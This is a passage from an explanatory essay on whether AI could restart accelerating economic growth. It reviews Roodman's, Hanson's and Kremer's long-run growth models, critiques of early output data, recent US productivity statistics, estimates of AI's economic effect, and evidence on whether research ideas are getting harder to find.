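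Roodman does not think output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could collapse as well as explode. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated boom ended in a crash.

He also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and using it to forecast output on that date. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his summary for the foundation Open Philanthropy, reports that actual output was above at least 90% of the simulated paths in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been unusually low at every date since 1990. The model therefore underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and has overestimated it in recent decades.

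A curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of almost 9% a year in 2026, while the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1%. The model overshoots because it bases growth only on the size of the economy, so decades without acceleration barely affect its forecast. The 2047 date therefore deserves very little weight, even if the long-run tendency behind it is real.

### Separate growth modes

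The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. Total growth can speed up this way even if each part of the economy grows at a constant rate. For example, if an old economy of size 100 doubles every thousand years and a new one of size 1 doubles every fifteen, the new one hardly affects the total for decades. After about a century the two are the same size, and soon the total is growing almost as fast as the new one.

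Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two models of this kind to estimates of world output over two million years. One adds the modes. The other, which he prefers, also allows an old mode and a new one to reinforce or displace each other.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
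| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both models were off by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for a simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But one would expect the two models to fit better, because they have more adjustable parameters.

In the preferred model, each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it. Hanson calculated that another jump of that size would make the world economy double every one to three weeks, and he thought the change might well come within a century. But he had only three earlier jumps to go on, and he got the third only by counting the growth of animal brains as a mode. The preferred model has also forecast poorly since. It predicted that industry would become the dominant mode in 2020, with a doubling time of 6.3 years, whereas Roodman's figures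 show that output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

### How good are the early figures?

Determining whether growth followed a smooth curve or a few jumps requires good estimates of growth before the industrial revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the sources of these estimates and concluded that most are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

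That book is presumably the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer used for this period. They wrote of their methods, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Many later estimates depend on theirs. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. Roodman built his series on Maddison's figures and filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His fit to output is therefore not independent support for Kremer's fit to population.

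The apparent acceleration in population growth well before the industrial revolution could come from an error in the estimate for AD 1. In Kremer's data, population grew by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.061% a year between AD 1 and 1500. By a rough calculation, the two rates would be the same if 230 million people were alive in AD 1, instead of 170 million. That is about 36% more, and Roodman cites an uncertainty of 75% either way for that date.

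Long intervals between early dates can also make early growth look slower, as with Perreault's pots, but they cannot explain the whole rise in growth rates. A population growing 1% a year for two thousand years would become more than 400 million times as large, so people in the distant past cannot have sustained anything like modern growth.

Garfinkel accepts that growth rose enormously in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he doubts that this continued an older trend. He thinks a one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. He argues that farming economies grew mainly by clearing land and spreading crops and animals, so Kremer probably overstates the role of invention. Even the growth after 1500 owed a lot to the lucky arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

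In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano accepted most of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He argued that if the early figures are worthless, they can't be evidence against smooth acceleration either, and that the better data since 1500 show growth rising continuously. In his view, the belief in separate revolutions comes from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects. Garfinkel replied that growth would also appear to rise continuously during a transition lasting a few centuries, so the data since 1500 can't distinguish between the two views.

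Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested too strict a claim, that the growth rate is proportional to size (B = 1). He is right that growth is superexponential for any exponent B above zero, and that the formula still reaches infinity in finite time. This matters because Garfinkel's own regression on population up to 1700 put B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 and includes moderate acceleration, but it also includes zero, which means no acceleration. Roodman's point shows that the hypothesis remains possible but doesn't provide evidence for it, and his own finding that nineteenth-century growth broke with the earlier pattern counts in favour of jumps.

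Growth is far faster now than it was a thousand years ago, but nobody knows whether it was already accelerating before 1500.

### Why the trend broke around 1960

Growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that output growth also fell far behind its long-run trend during the century, and that it had slowed over the last fifty years.

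Kremer's loop offers the start of an explanation. Human biology limits how fast population can grow, while technology in his simple model improves faster and faster, so technology eventually outpaces population and income per person starts to rise. As people got richer, they had fewer children. Had they kept having as many as they could support, population growth would only have fallen behind technology. Kremer lists several reasons economists have given for the drop in fertility, including that higher wages, particularly women's, make time spent raising children more costly, and that parents spend more on educating each child.

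As a result, more food no longer led to more people. Output kept growing, but people spent the gains on houses, cars and schooling, and the number of people who might have ideas no longer kept pace. Kremer's extended model, which allows for this change, can end in steady growth. Growth in the model slows as people become rich, without the famine or environmental collapse of the usual overpopulation story.

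The explanation is plausible but does not fit everywhere. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, Roodman notes, yet income per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. If slower population growth holds back ideas, one might expect American growth to have slowed much earlier. It may have held steady partly because Americans also use foreign ideas and because rich countries moved more of their workers into research.

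AI Impacts points out that the historical data do not show whether growth sped up because there were more people or because the economy was larger, since the two rose together for most of history. If economic size was enough by itself, growth should have continued to accelerate after 1960, but it did not. That slowdown is unsurprising if population was what mattered. The twentieth century is therefore evidence for the population explanation, although it is only one case, and growth might have slowed for other reasons, such as ideas becoming harder to find.

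### If AI supplied the missing researchers

If a shortage of researchers ended the acceleration, AI that could do research might restart it, because a company can buy more computers much faster than a society can raise and train more scientists.

A simple example by Roodman, published by Open Philanthropy, shows why this matters. An economy has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The growth rate rises only because the economy can use its output to increase every input, including labour and technology. Since 1960 richer societies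 have not turned extra output into more people, but with AI they could turn it into more research.

On the smooth view of history, growth would then begin to climb again from its present level, but restoring the old loop would not by itself produce a sudden explosion. If growth started at 3.1% a year and followed a curve with Roodman's B of 0.55, it would take about forty years to reach 10% and almost sixty to reach infinity. This would easily count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. A faster takeoff would require AI to feed back into growth more strongly than people ever did. That may well happen, since programmers can copy software in seconds while a child takes decades to become a scientist, but we can't tell from the historical curve how much stronger the feedback would be.

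Hanson's view allows a much more abrupt change. In his illustration, a new growth mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in one year and by 6% in the next, which would take 3% growth to about 3.2%. Within six years of that barely visible start, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson suggests computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause, but the sequence of past modes does not by itself indicate that AI would cause the next one or when it would begin.

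If Garfinkel is right that the industrial revolution was a one-off, there is no historical trend for AI to restore. The slowdown Korotayev expects would be uncertain too, because it depends on falling population growth, which would matter less if machines could do the research. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, by Holden Karnofsky, argues that the case for explosive growth would be weaker without the historical pattern but would still hold. The case rests mainly on economic models, most of which imply that growth would explode if AI took over both research and the production of goods. Karnofsky adds that past growth has been far from constant whether or not that pattern is real, so a century or two of steady growth does not rule out another large increase.

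## What productivity statistics show

If AI were already taking over research and production, productivity growth should be rising. US productivity growth has risen since 2019, but only back to its post-war average, and economists attribute little of the rise to AI. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense requires output to grow by about 19% a year, while American output per hour is growing by about 2%.

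### A century of American productivity

American productivity has grown quickly in some periods and slowly in others, with no upward trend in the growth rate. In the table, the labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) figures for 1920–1970 come from the economist Robert Gordon (2016), as do the TFP figures for the next two periods. Labour productivity for those two periods comes from Chad Syverson (2017), and the last two rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Gordon's figures cover the whole economy, while Syverson's and the Bureau's leave out farms and government. The sources' periods also start and end a year or two apart, so small differences between rows mean little.

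| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | Doubling time | TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 2.8% | 25 years | 1.9% |
| About 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 47 years | 0.6% |
| About 1995–2005 | 2.8% | 25 years | 1.0% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 years | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 32 years | 1.0% |

TFP, the usual proxy for technology, grew fastest in the decades before most firms had a computer. Labour productivity growth returned to its old pace for about ten years from 1995, as computers rapidly became cheaper and firms such as large retailers reorganised around them. That surge faded around 2005, so the 2008 financial crisis cannot have started the slowdown, though it may have worsened it.

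Britain has done much worse. Its output per hour grew roughly 2.3% a year between 1974 and 2008, but only about 0.5% a year between 2008 and 2020. Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills (2020) calculated that by the end of 2018 British labour productivity was almost 20% below its earlier trend. British firms could buy the same software and smartphones as American ones, so productivity must depend on much besides the available technology. A slow decade in one country is therefore poor evidence that invention has slowed.

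### Gordon and the great inventions

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon argues that the century after 1870 was exceptional because so many of its improvements could happen only once. Electric light, running water, sewers, the car and modern medicine changed almost every part of daily life. Running water freed households from carrying water, for example, and later improvements to plumbing can't save that work again. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, but has hardly become faster since the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958.

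Gordon thought computers changed a narrower part of life, mainly communication, entertainment and office work, and that most of their effect on productivity was over by 2004. He expected labour productivity to grow by only 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040, partly because education levels were no longer rising as fast.

Gordon's history is more convincing than his forecast. The growth figures support his claim that 1920–1970 was unusual, but a list of past inventions can't show how important the next ones will be. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, objects that much better instruments and computers now let scientists make discoveries that earlier scientists could not.

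The forecast has also done badly so far. Labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Gordon has a bet with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who thinks growth will average more than 1.8% a year over the 2020s. Gordon would win only if growth fell to about 1% a year for the rest of the decade.

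### Constant amounts or constant percentages

*Additive Growth* (Thomas Philippon, 2022), a study of 23 countries since 1890, found that total factor productivity has tended to grow by constant amounts, rather than by the roughly constant percentage each year that most growth models assume. Philippon argued that new ideas add to existing knowledge without multiplying it.

If productivity grows linearly, it rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls even though invention has not slowed in absolute terms. This would explain part of the slowdown that troubles Gordon.

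Gordon's figures allow a rough check of how much of the slowdown would occur if TFP rose by a constant amount each year. TFP growth of 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 takes an index from 100 to 255, an average gain of 3.1 points a year. If TFP had kept gaining 3.1 points a year, it would have grown by about 1.1% a year from 1970 to 1994. It actually grew by 0.6% a year, so a constant yearly gain explains more than half of the drop in the growth rate, but not all of it.

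The pattern also fails over shorter periods. With TFP in 1990 set to 100, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures imply gains of about 0.9 points a year in the 1990s, 1.5 in 2000–2007, 0.7 in 2007–2019 and 1.3 since then. Philippon himself finds dates at which the yearly gain jumped, including one in the United States in the early 1930s. His result is a good reason not to assume a constant growth rate by default, but it can't rule out another jump.

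Output per hour rises by increasing amounts even when TFP does not, because better technology makes investment more worthwhile and firms buy more equipment. Living standards therefore need not grow in a straight line.

### The latest figures

The March 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put American labour productivity growth at 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. By August, the Bureau had lowered the 2025 figure to 2.1%. Times of Oman reports that productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, meaning it would grow 3.6% in a year at that quarter's pace. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, the same as the average annual growth since 1947.

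Some of this growth comes from firms adding equipment and software, for instance in data centres, rather than from better technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 1.5 percentage points of the 3.0% growth in 2024 to TFP and 1.1 to additional capital per hour worked. In 2025 TFP contributed 0.8 points, slightly less than its average of 0.9 since 1987.

Annualised quarterly figures can make a small rise in productivity look like a boom. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced annualised productivity growth of 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025. Productivity had risen by about 1.2% during the quarter and by only 1.9% over the previous year. Annualising also magnifies errors. If statisticians overestimate a quarter's output by 0.25%, annualised growth will be about one percentage point too high.

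Productivity growth also swings widely from one quarter to the next. August figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics put annualised growth in the business sector, which includes farms, at −1.0%, 4.5%, 5.2% and 1.6% for the four quarters of 2025, then 0.6% and 1.2% for the first two quarters of 2026. These swings are too abrupt to reflect changes in American technology.

Revisions add to the confusion. The bureau first put nonfarm productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, and later at 1.6%. It first estimated growth in early 2026 at 0.8%, cut that to 0.3% in June (Quartz, 2026), and had raised it back to 0.8% by August. The 3.6% figure for the third quarter of 2026 may well have been too low. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government later raised its estimate of that quarter's economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3%.

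### Why a lasting change takes years to detect

Averaging over several years removes much of this noise, but slowly. If growth in a single year typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points, and these deviations are independent, the average over n years has a standard error of 1.5/√n points. A typical deviation of 1.5 points is plausible given that annual growth has ranged from −1.5% to 3.0% since 2021.

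Productivity growth since 2019 has been about 0.7 percentage points higher than in 2007–2019. With almost seven years of data, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so a rise of this size could easily be chance. Even if economists knew the earlier trend exactly, they would need about 18 years of data to shrink the error to half the size of the rise. The wait is probably shorter, because a rebound often follows a bad year, but it would still take years.

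The pandemic makes the recent average even harder to interpret. When firms laid off mainly younger and less educated workers in 2020, the average skill of those still working jumped, and it fell again as the economy reopened. Such shifts in the workforce can change output per hour even if no individual worker becomes more or less productive.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that assumes the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. Using past data, the model estimates that the probability of being in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 was 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP).

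The same gap between the two measures appeared in the mid-1990s. When the researchers ran the model on data only up to 1997, the results did not clearly show whether a boom had begun, although one had. They see this as grounds for cautious optimism about AI, but the evidence is fairly weak because the 1990s are a single case and a temporary burst of investment would also raise labour productivity before TFP.

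AI abilities have improved very quickly, while productivity growth has only returned to average. Economists usually explain such a gap by bad measurement, a delay before the technology raises productivity, or the small share of the economy's work it affects.

### Output that statisticians miss

Official statistics value most things at their market price, so they miss much of the benefit of free maps, searches and chatbots. They also measure changes in quality poorly. If a phone replaces a camera, a map and a music player, measured output can fall even though the phone's owner is better off.

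But errors of this kind are old, and they can explain a slowdown only if they grew. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2019) estimated that American statistics understated growth by roughly half a percentage point a year because of how they treat discontinued products and their replacements. The figure was similar in the fast decade after 1995 and the slow one that followed. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf (2016) found that correcting the prices of computer hardware made the slowdown larger, because the United States had produced more of that hardware before 2005.

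Syverson calculated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if labour productivity had kept growing at 2.8% a year after 2004, rather than 1.3%. The largest estimates of what free digital services were worth to consumers came to only about a third of that. The slowdown was also no larger in countries where people used digital technology more, though it should have been if statisticians were missing digital output.

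AI could introduce new errors into productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, point out that the American national accounts have no separate entry for AI. A free chatbot that replaces a paid tutor would lower measured output. But even an error of two percentage points could not hide growth of 19% a year.

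### Steam, electricity and the J-curve

Important technologies have often taken decades to affect productivity. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2004) found that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth until 1830, then 0.2 points until 1850, and about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned so much coal that water power was often cheaper. Steam became important to the whole economy only when railways and ships used efficient high-pressure engines.

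Electric motors transformed factories only in the 1920s, about forty years after commercial electric lighting appeared in 1879, according to a timeline by the San Francisco Fed (2026). Factories had run all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with an electric motor. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the building around the work.

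Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson (2021) added a measurement problem to this explanation, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a week. The firm then assigns five of them to reorganise its work around AI, so output falls to 95 while hours stay the same. Measured productivity drops by 5% because statisticians do not count the new procedures as output. When the five return to their usual work, the firm produces 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the real improvement on the starting point is 10%. The dip and later rise look like a J when plotted over time.

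"The Productivity J-Curve" estimated that counting the intangible investment associated with computer hardware and software would make the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than the official one. That uncounted investment had accumulated over decades, so its effect on growth in any one year was much smaller.

Delay probably explains part of the present gap, since firms are spending heavily on AI and have only begun to change how they work. But disappointing figures are equally consistent with a boom that is delayed and one that never comes. We also can't use the delays after steam and electricity to predict when an AI boom would arrive, because a firm can start using software far faster than it can rebuild a factory.

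### A small share of the work

A technology can also be very good at what it does and still have little effect on overall productivity. If workers use AI in 5% of their hours and it saves 20% of the time in those hours, it saves 1% of all working time, and output per hour rises by about 1%. These figures are not far from what Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found when they surveyed American workers in 2025.

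| Share of hours in which workers use AI | Time saved in those hours | Total rise in output per hour | Extra growth per year, if spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 0.1 points |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| 40% | 20% | 9% | 0.8 points |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 2.3 points |

In the second row, AI does its share of the work instantly, but output per hour rises by only 5% because the work in the other 95% of hours takes as long as before. Better models do little for productivity unless people also use them for more of their work. This is probably the main reason that benchmark scores can rise sharply while productivity hardly rises, and it doesn't depend on output being unmeasured or on a long delay before gains appear.

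The calculation assumes that people turn the time they save into more output. This often overstates the gain in output, since someone who finishes a report early may have to wait for a colleague to approve it. But the calculation can also understate the gain, because AI sometimes does work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

AI does a small share of work now, but that share can change quickly. This matters for takeoff because the share could rise from 5% to 40% in a few years without any further breakthrough, which would raise productivity growth a good deal even if AI abilities had stopped improving.

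### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

How long such a rise would last depends on what kind of technology AI is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope.

The light bulb made work safer and helped workers see, so productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had it, productivity stayed at the higher level but returned to its old growth rate. Each row of the table above describes a change like this. In the first row, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years and then nothing.

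The dynamo, which supplied electricity, is a general-purpose technology. People use such a technology almost everywhere, its makers keep improving it, and it leads others to invent new products and ways of working. Each of those inventions has its own light-bulb effect, and the effects overlap, so growth can stay high for decades.

The microscope is an example of what economists call an invention of a method of invention. It makes research cheaper and faster, so it can raise growth even in fields unrelated to optics. AI that improved AI research would be another example, and it would also improve its own successor, which is the feedback loop Good described.

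Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has the characteristics of both a dynamo and a microscope. They also warn that past productivity growth includes gains from earlier computers and software that are now fading, which forecasts often overlook. If those gains had been adding half a percentage point a year, AI would have to add the same amount just to keep growth where it was.

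### What economists attribute to AI

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects changes from before generative AI spread, but they expect AI's eventual effect to be large and lasting. In a July 2026 note, the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise finds limited signs of a broad transformation in the output and employment data.

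Data on individual industries suggest a slightly larger role for AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that productivity growth roughly doubled, from 1.2% a year in the 2010s to 2.5% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, but the gains were concentrated. The industries that contributed least, which make up about 64% of the economy, together added nothing.

They also found that productivity grew about 2 percentage points faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. AI may raise productivity, or fast-growing industries may be quicker to try it. AI use poorly predicted which industries had produced the national pickup, since manufacturing used less AI than the information industry but its contribution rose more. Highfill and Samuels's results are also mixed, since their main model suggests that AI raises productivity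 but an alternative version gives less robust evidence.

Executives surveyed by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) in *AI, Productivity, and Work* report that AI has made their firms more productive, but the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive.

Forecasts for the next decade differ much more than estimates of the effect so far. BMO Economics reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude and so has an interest in a high figure, estimated in November 2025 that current models could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth. It later lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, after allowing for tasks that the AI fails to complete.

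The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the sceptics, writes that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). Brynjolfsson, in the same article, sees the potential for massive gains. Acemoglu's estimate is an exposure calculation like the one above. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile to use it for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks, TFP would rise by roughly 0.7% in total over the decade.

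Most of the disagreement is about Acemoglu's estimate that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks. Anthropic's estimate is far larger because it assumes that AI will spread through the economy within ten years. Acemoglu's figure now looks too low, because he based it on what AI could do by early 2024, and Carollo and colleagues note that new models complete increasingly long software tasks. Anthropic's figure looks too high unless firms adopt AI unusually quickly.

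Even Anthropic's original estimate, added to the current 2.2%, would bring labour productivity growth to only about 4% a year. But neither Anthropic nor Acemoglu accounts for the possibility that AI speeds up research. If it does, their forecasts could be far too low. The effect of faster research on growth depends on whether new ideas are becoming harder to find.

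## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

The United States puts far more people and money into research than it did in the 1930s, yet its productivity grows no faster. Many economists conclude that each further improvement takes more research than the last. If so, AI that does research would have to do more and more of it just to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

### Research effort and research productivity

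Economists split technological growth into two parts:

growth rate of technology = research effort × research productivity

Research effort is the number of researchers, or research spending divided by researchers' wages. Research productivity is growth divided by research effort, so growth equals productivity times effort by definition. If a country doubles its researchers and still grows by 2% a year, its research productivity has halved, whatever the reason.

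To predict growth, economists need a theory of why research productivity changes. The usual one is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, perhaps because rival labs often chase the same discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

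growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If β is positive, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder, so the growth rate falls unless research effort rises. When R is fixed, the model reduces to Ord's equation with r = 1 − β, so technology grows exponentially if β is 0 and linearly if β is 1.

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer assumed that β was 0, as Kremer's simple population model does. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, explains in *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* that Romer chose this value largely for convenience. In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that the assumption did not fit the twentieth century. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million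 in 1987. If β were 0, growth should have become about five times as fast, but it did not speed up by anything close to that.

Ideas might get harder to find because an invention is only valuable if it beats the best existing one, and the best keeps improving. A new cholesterol drug, for example, has to compete with effective older drugs that are now cheap. Researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams.

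### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

Romer's assumption could still hold for each product separately. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product keeps the same number of researchers and improves at the same rate as before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tests this by measuring research productivity within individual technologies as well as for the whole economy. Both the 2017 paper and the version published in 2020 conclude that research productivity is falling sharply.

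Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year with continuous compounding. They treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the R&D spending of some forty chip companies and equipment makers and divided it by the wages of skilled workers. Research effort grew 18-fold for the same growth rate, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its initial level. That is a drop of nearly 7% a year, or a halving about every ten years.

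The size of the fall depends on which spending counts as chip research. Productivity fell eightfold under a narrow definition and 26-fold under a broad one. For Intel alone it fell 347-fold, but that figure mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research.

Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of American crop yields with research on seeds. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn and soybean seeds grew about 23-fold, with no matching rise in yield growth. The results are less dramatic when research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. By that broader measure, corn research grew only fivefold, and research productivity for cotton rose.

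Julian Alston and Philip Pardey, who study agricultural research, object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (2022) to dividing each year's growth by the same year's research. They argue that research adds to a stock of knowledge, which raises productivity over many later years and can also lose its value. The delay alone would not remove the decline in growth per unit of research, because if research effort has been rising steadily, its level twenty years earlier was rising too. The loss of value may matter more. If pests adapt to a resistant crop variety, for example, breeders have to work just to keep yields where they are, and that work does not show up as growth.

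The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, while the drug industry's research effort has grown ninefold. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, so the overall fall by 2014 was fivefold. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by better survival with the number of published clinical trials. The years saved per 100,000 people for each published trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

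The cancer result is less reliable than the one for drugs, because a count of publications is a poor measure of effort. If effort is measured by all publications about cancer, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006, compared with 4.8 if only clinical trials are counted. Productivity also rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas in a field don't always get steadily harder to find.

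Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded companies, using sales growth as one measure of new ideas. Among 469 firms that they could follow over three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold, sales growth fell by more than half, and research productivity fell 9.2-fold. This is probably their weakest evidence, because successful companies tend to grow more slowly as they mature, even if ideas are no harder to find.

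"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) compares total factor productivity (TFP) growth across the whole US economy with spending on R&D, software and other intellectual property. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort grew 23-fold and research productivity, meaning TFP growth per unit of research effort, fell 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the increase in research effort, since TFP growth itself fell by less than half. New kinds of products therefore did not make up for diminishing returns within the old ones. At the average rate of decline, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

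Growth has lagged so far behind the number of researchers that measurement errors could hardly explain the gap. Crawford quotes a calculation by the blogger Scott Alexander that if growth had risen in step with the number of researchers, it would have gone from about 2% a year in 1930 to about 50% a year now.

### How fast ideas get harder

Chip ideas ran out more slowly than ideas in the whole economy, relative to how much each improved. Research productivity fell slightly faster for chips, but chips improved far more over that time. The measure β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips it is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3.

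The table gives the β estimates from the 2017 draft. The last column, calculated from them with λ = 1, shows how much more research it takes to maintain the same growth rate once the technology is twice as good.

| Technology | Period | β | Research needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Listed firms, various measures | three decades | 0.9 to 1.8 | 1.9 to 3.5 times |
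| Whole economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 6 times |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 110 times |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 14 to 80 times |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 150 times |

The lower figure for crops includes research on crop protection. Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine because they did not measure medical progress as a percentage growth rate.

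Chips thus had the mildest diminishing returns in the table. Their research productivity fell so fast because companies kept expanding their research, since better chips were useful almost everywhere. The spread in β matters because AI research could speed itself up indefinitely only if β is small enough compared with λ.

These values depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a chip with four times as many transistors is only twice as useful. Usefulness then grows half as fast as the transistor count, and β doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 even though the engineers did the same work. Estimates of β for AI will have the same problem because there is no agreed unit of AI ability.

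These estimates also depend on λ, which Bloom and colleagues set to 1. They argue that wages already correct for the most obvious reason that extra researchers might achieve less, which is that companies may hire the best people first. Later recruits would then earn less and so add less to measured effort. But wages do not correct for duplicated work. If λ were 0.75, β for chips would fall from 0.2 to 0.15, but research productivity would still have declined.

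### Is steady percentage growth a fair test?

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, asked why research productivity should be measured by comparing effort with percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Chip ideas became far easier to find if progress is measured by the number of transistors added to a chip instead of the percentage increase. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. A given amount of research therefore added more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971.

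Research productivity in the whole economy still falls if gains are measured in absolute terms rather than percentages, but by about 14-fold instead of 41-fold. This is because TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 1% gain was worth about three times as much at the end. In general, the absolute gain from a given amount of research rises over time if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1.

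DeLong's objection also doesn't apply to medicine. Life expectancy has tended to rise by a fairly constant number of years per decade, so Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life and numbers of drugs rather than in percentages, and they still found that research productivity fell.

Crawford accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this must stop growth. The equation supports him, because steady growth equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. Technology can therefore keep growing at a constant rate as long as research effort also grows at a constant rate. Crawford also quotes Alexander's rough guess that the ancient Greek world had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, although we are surely not making a thousand times as many great discoveries. Research productivity may therefore have been falling for most of history while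 progress continued.

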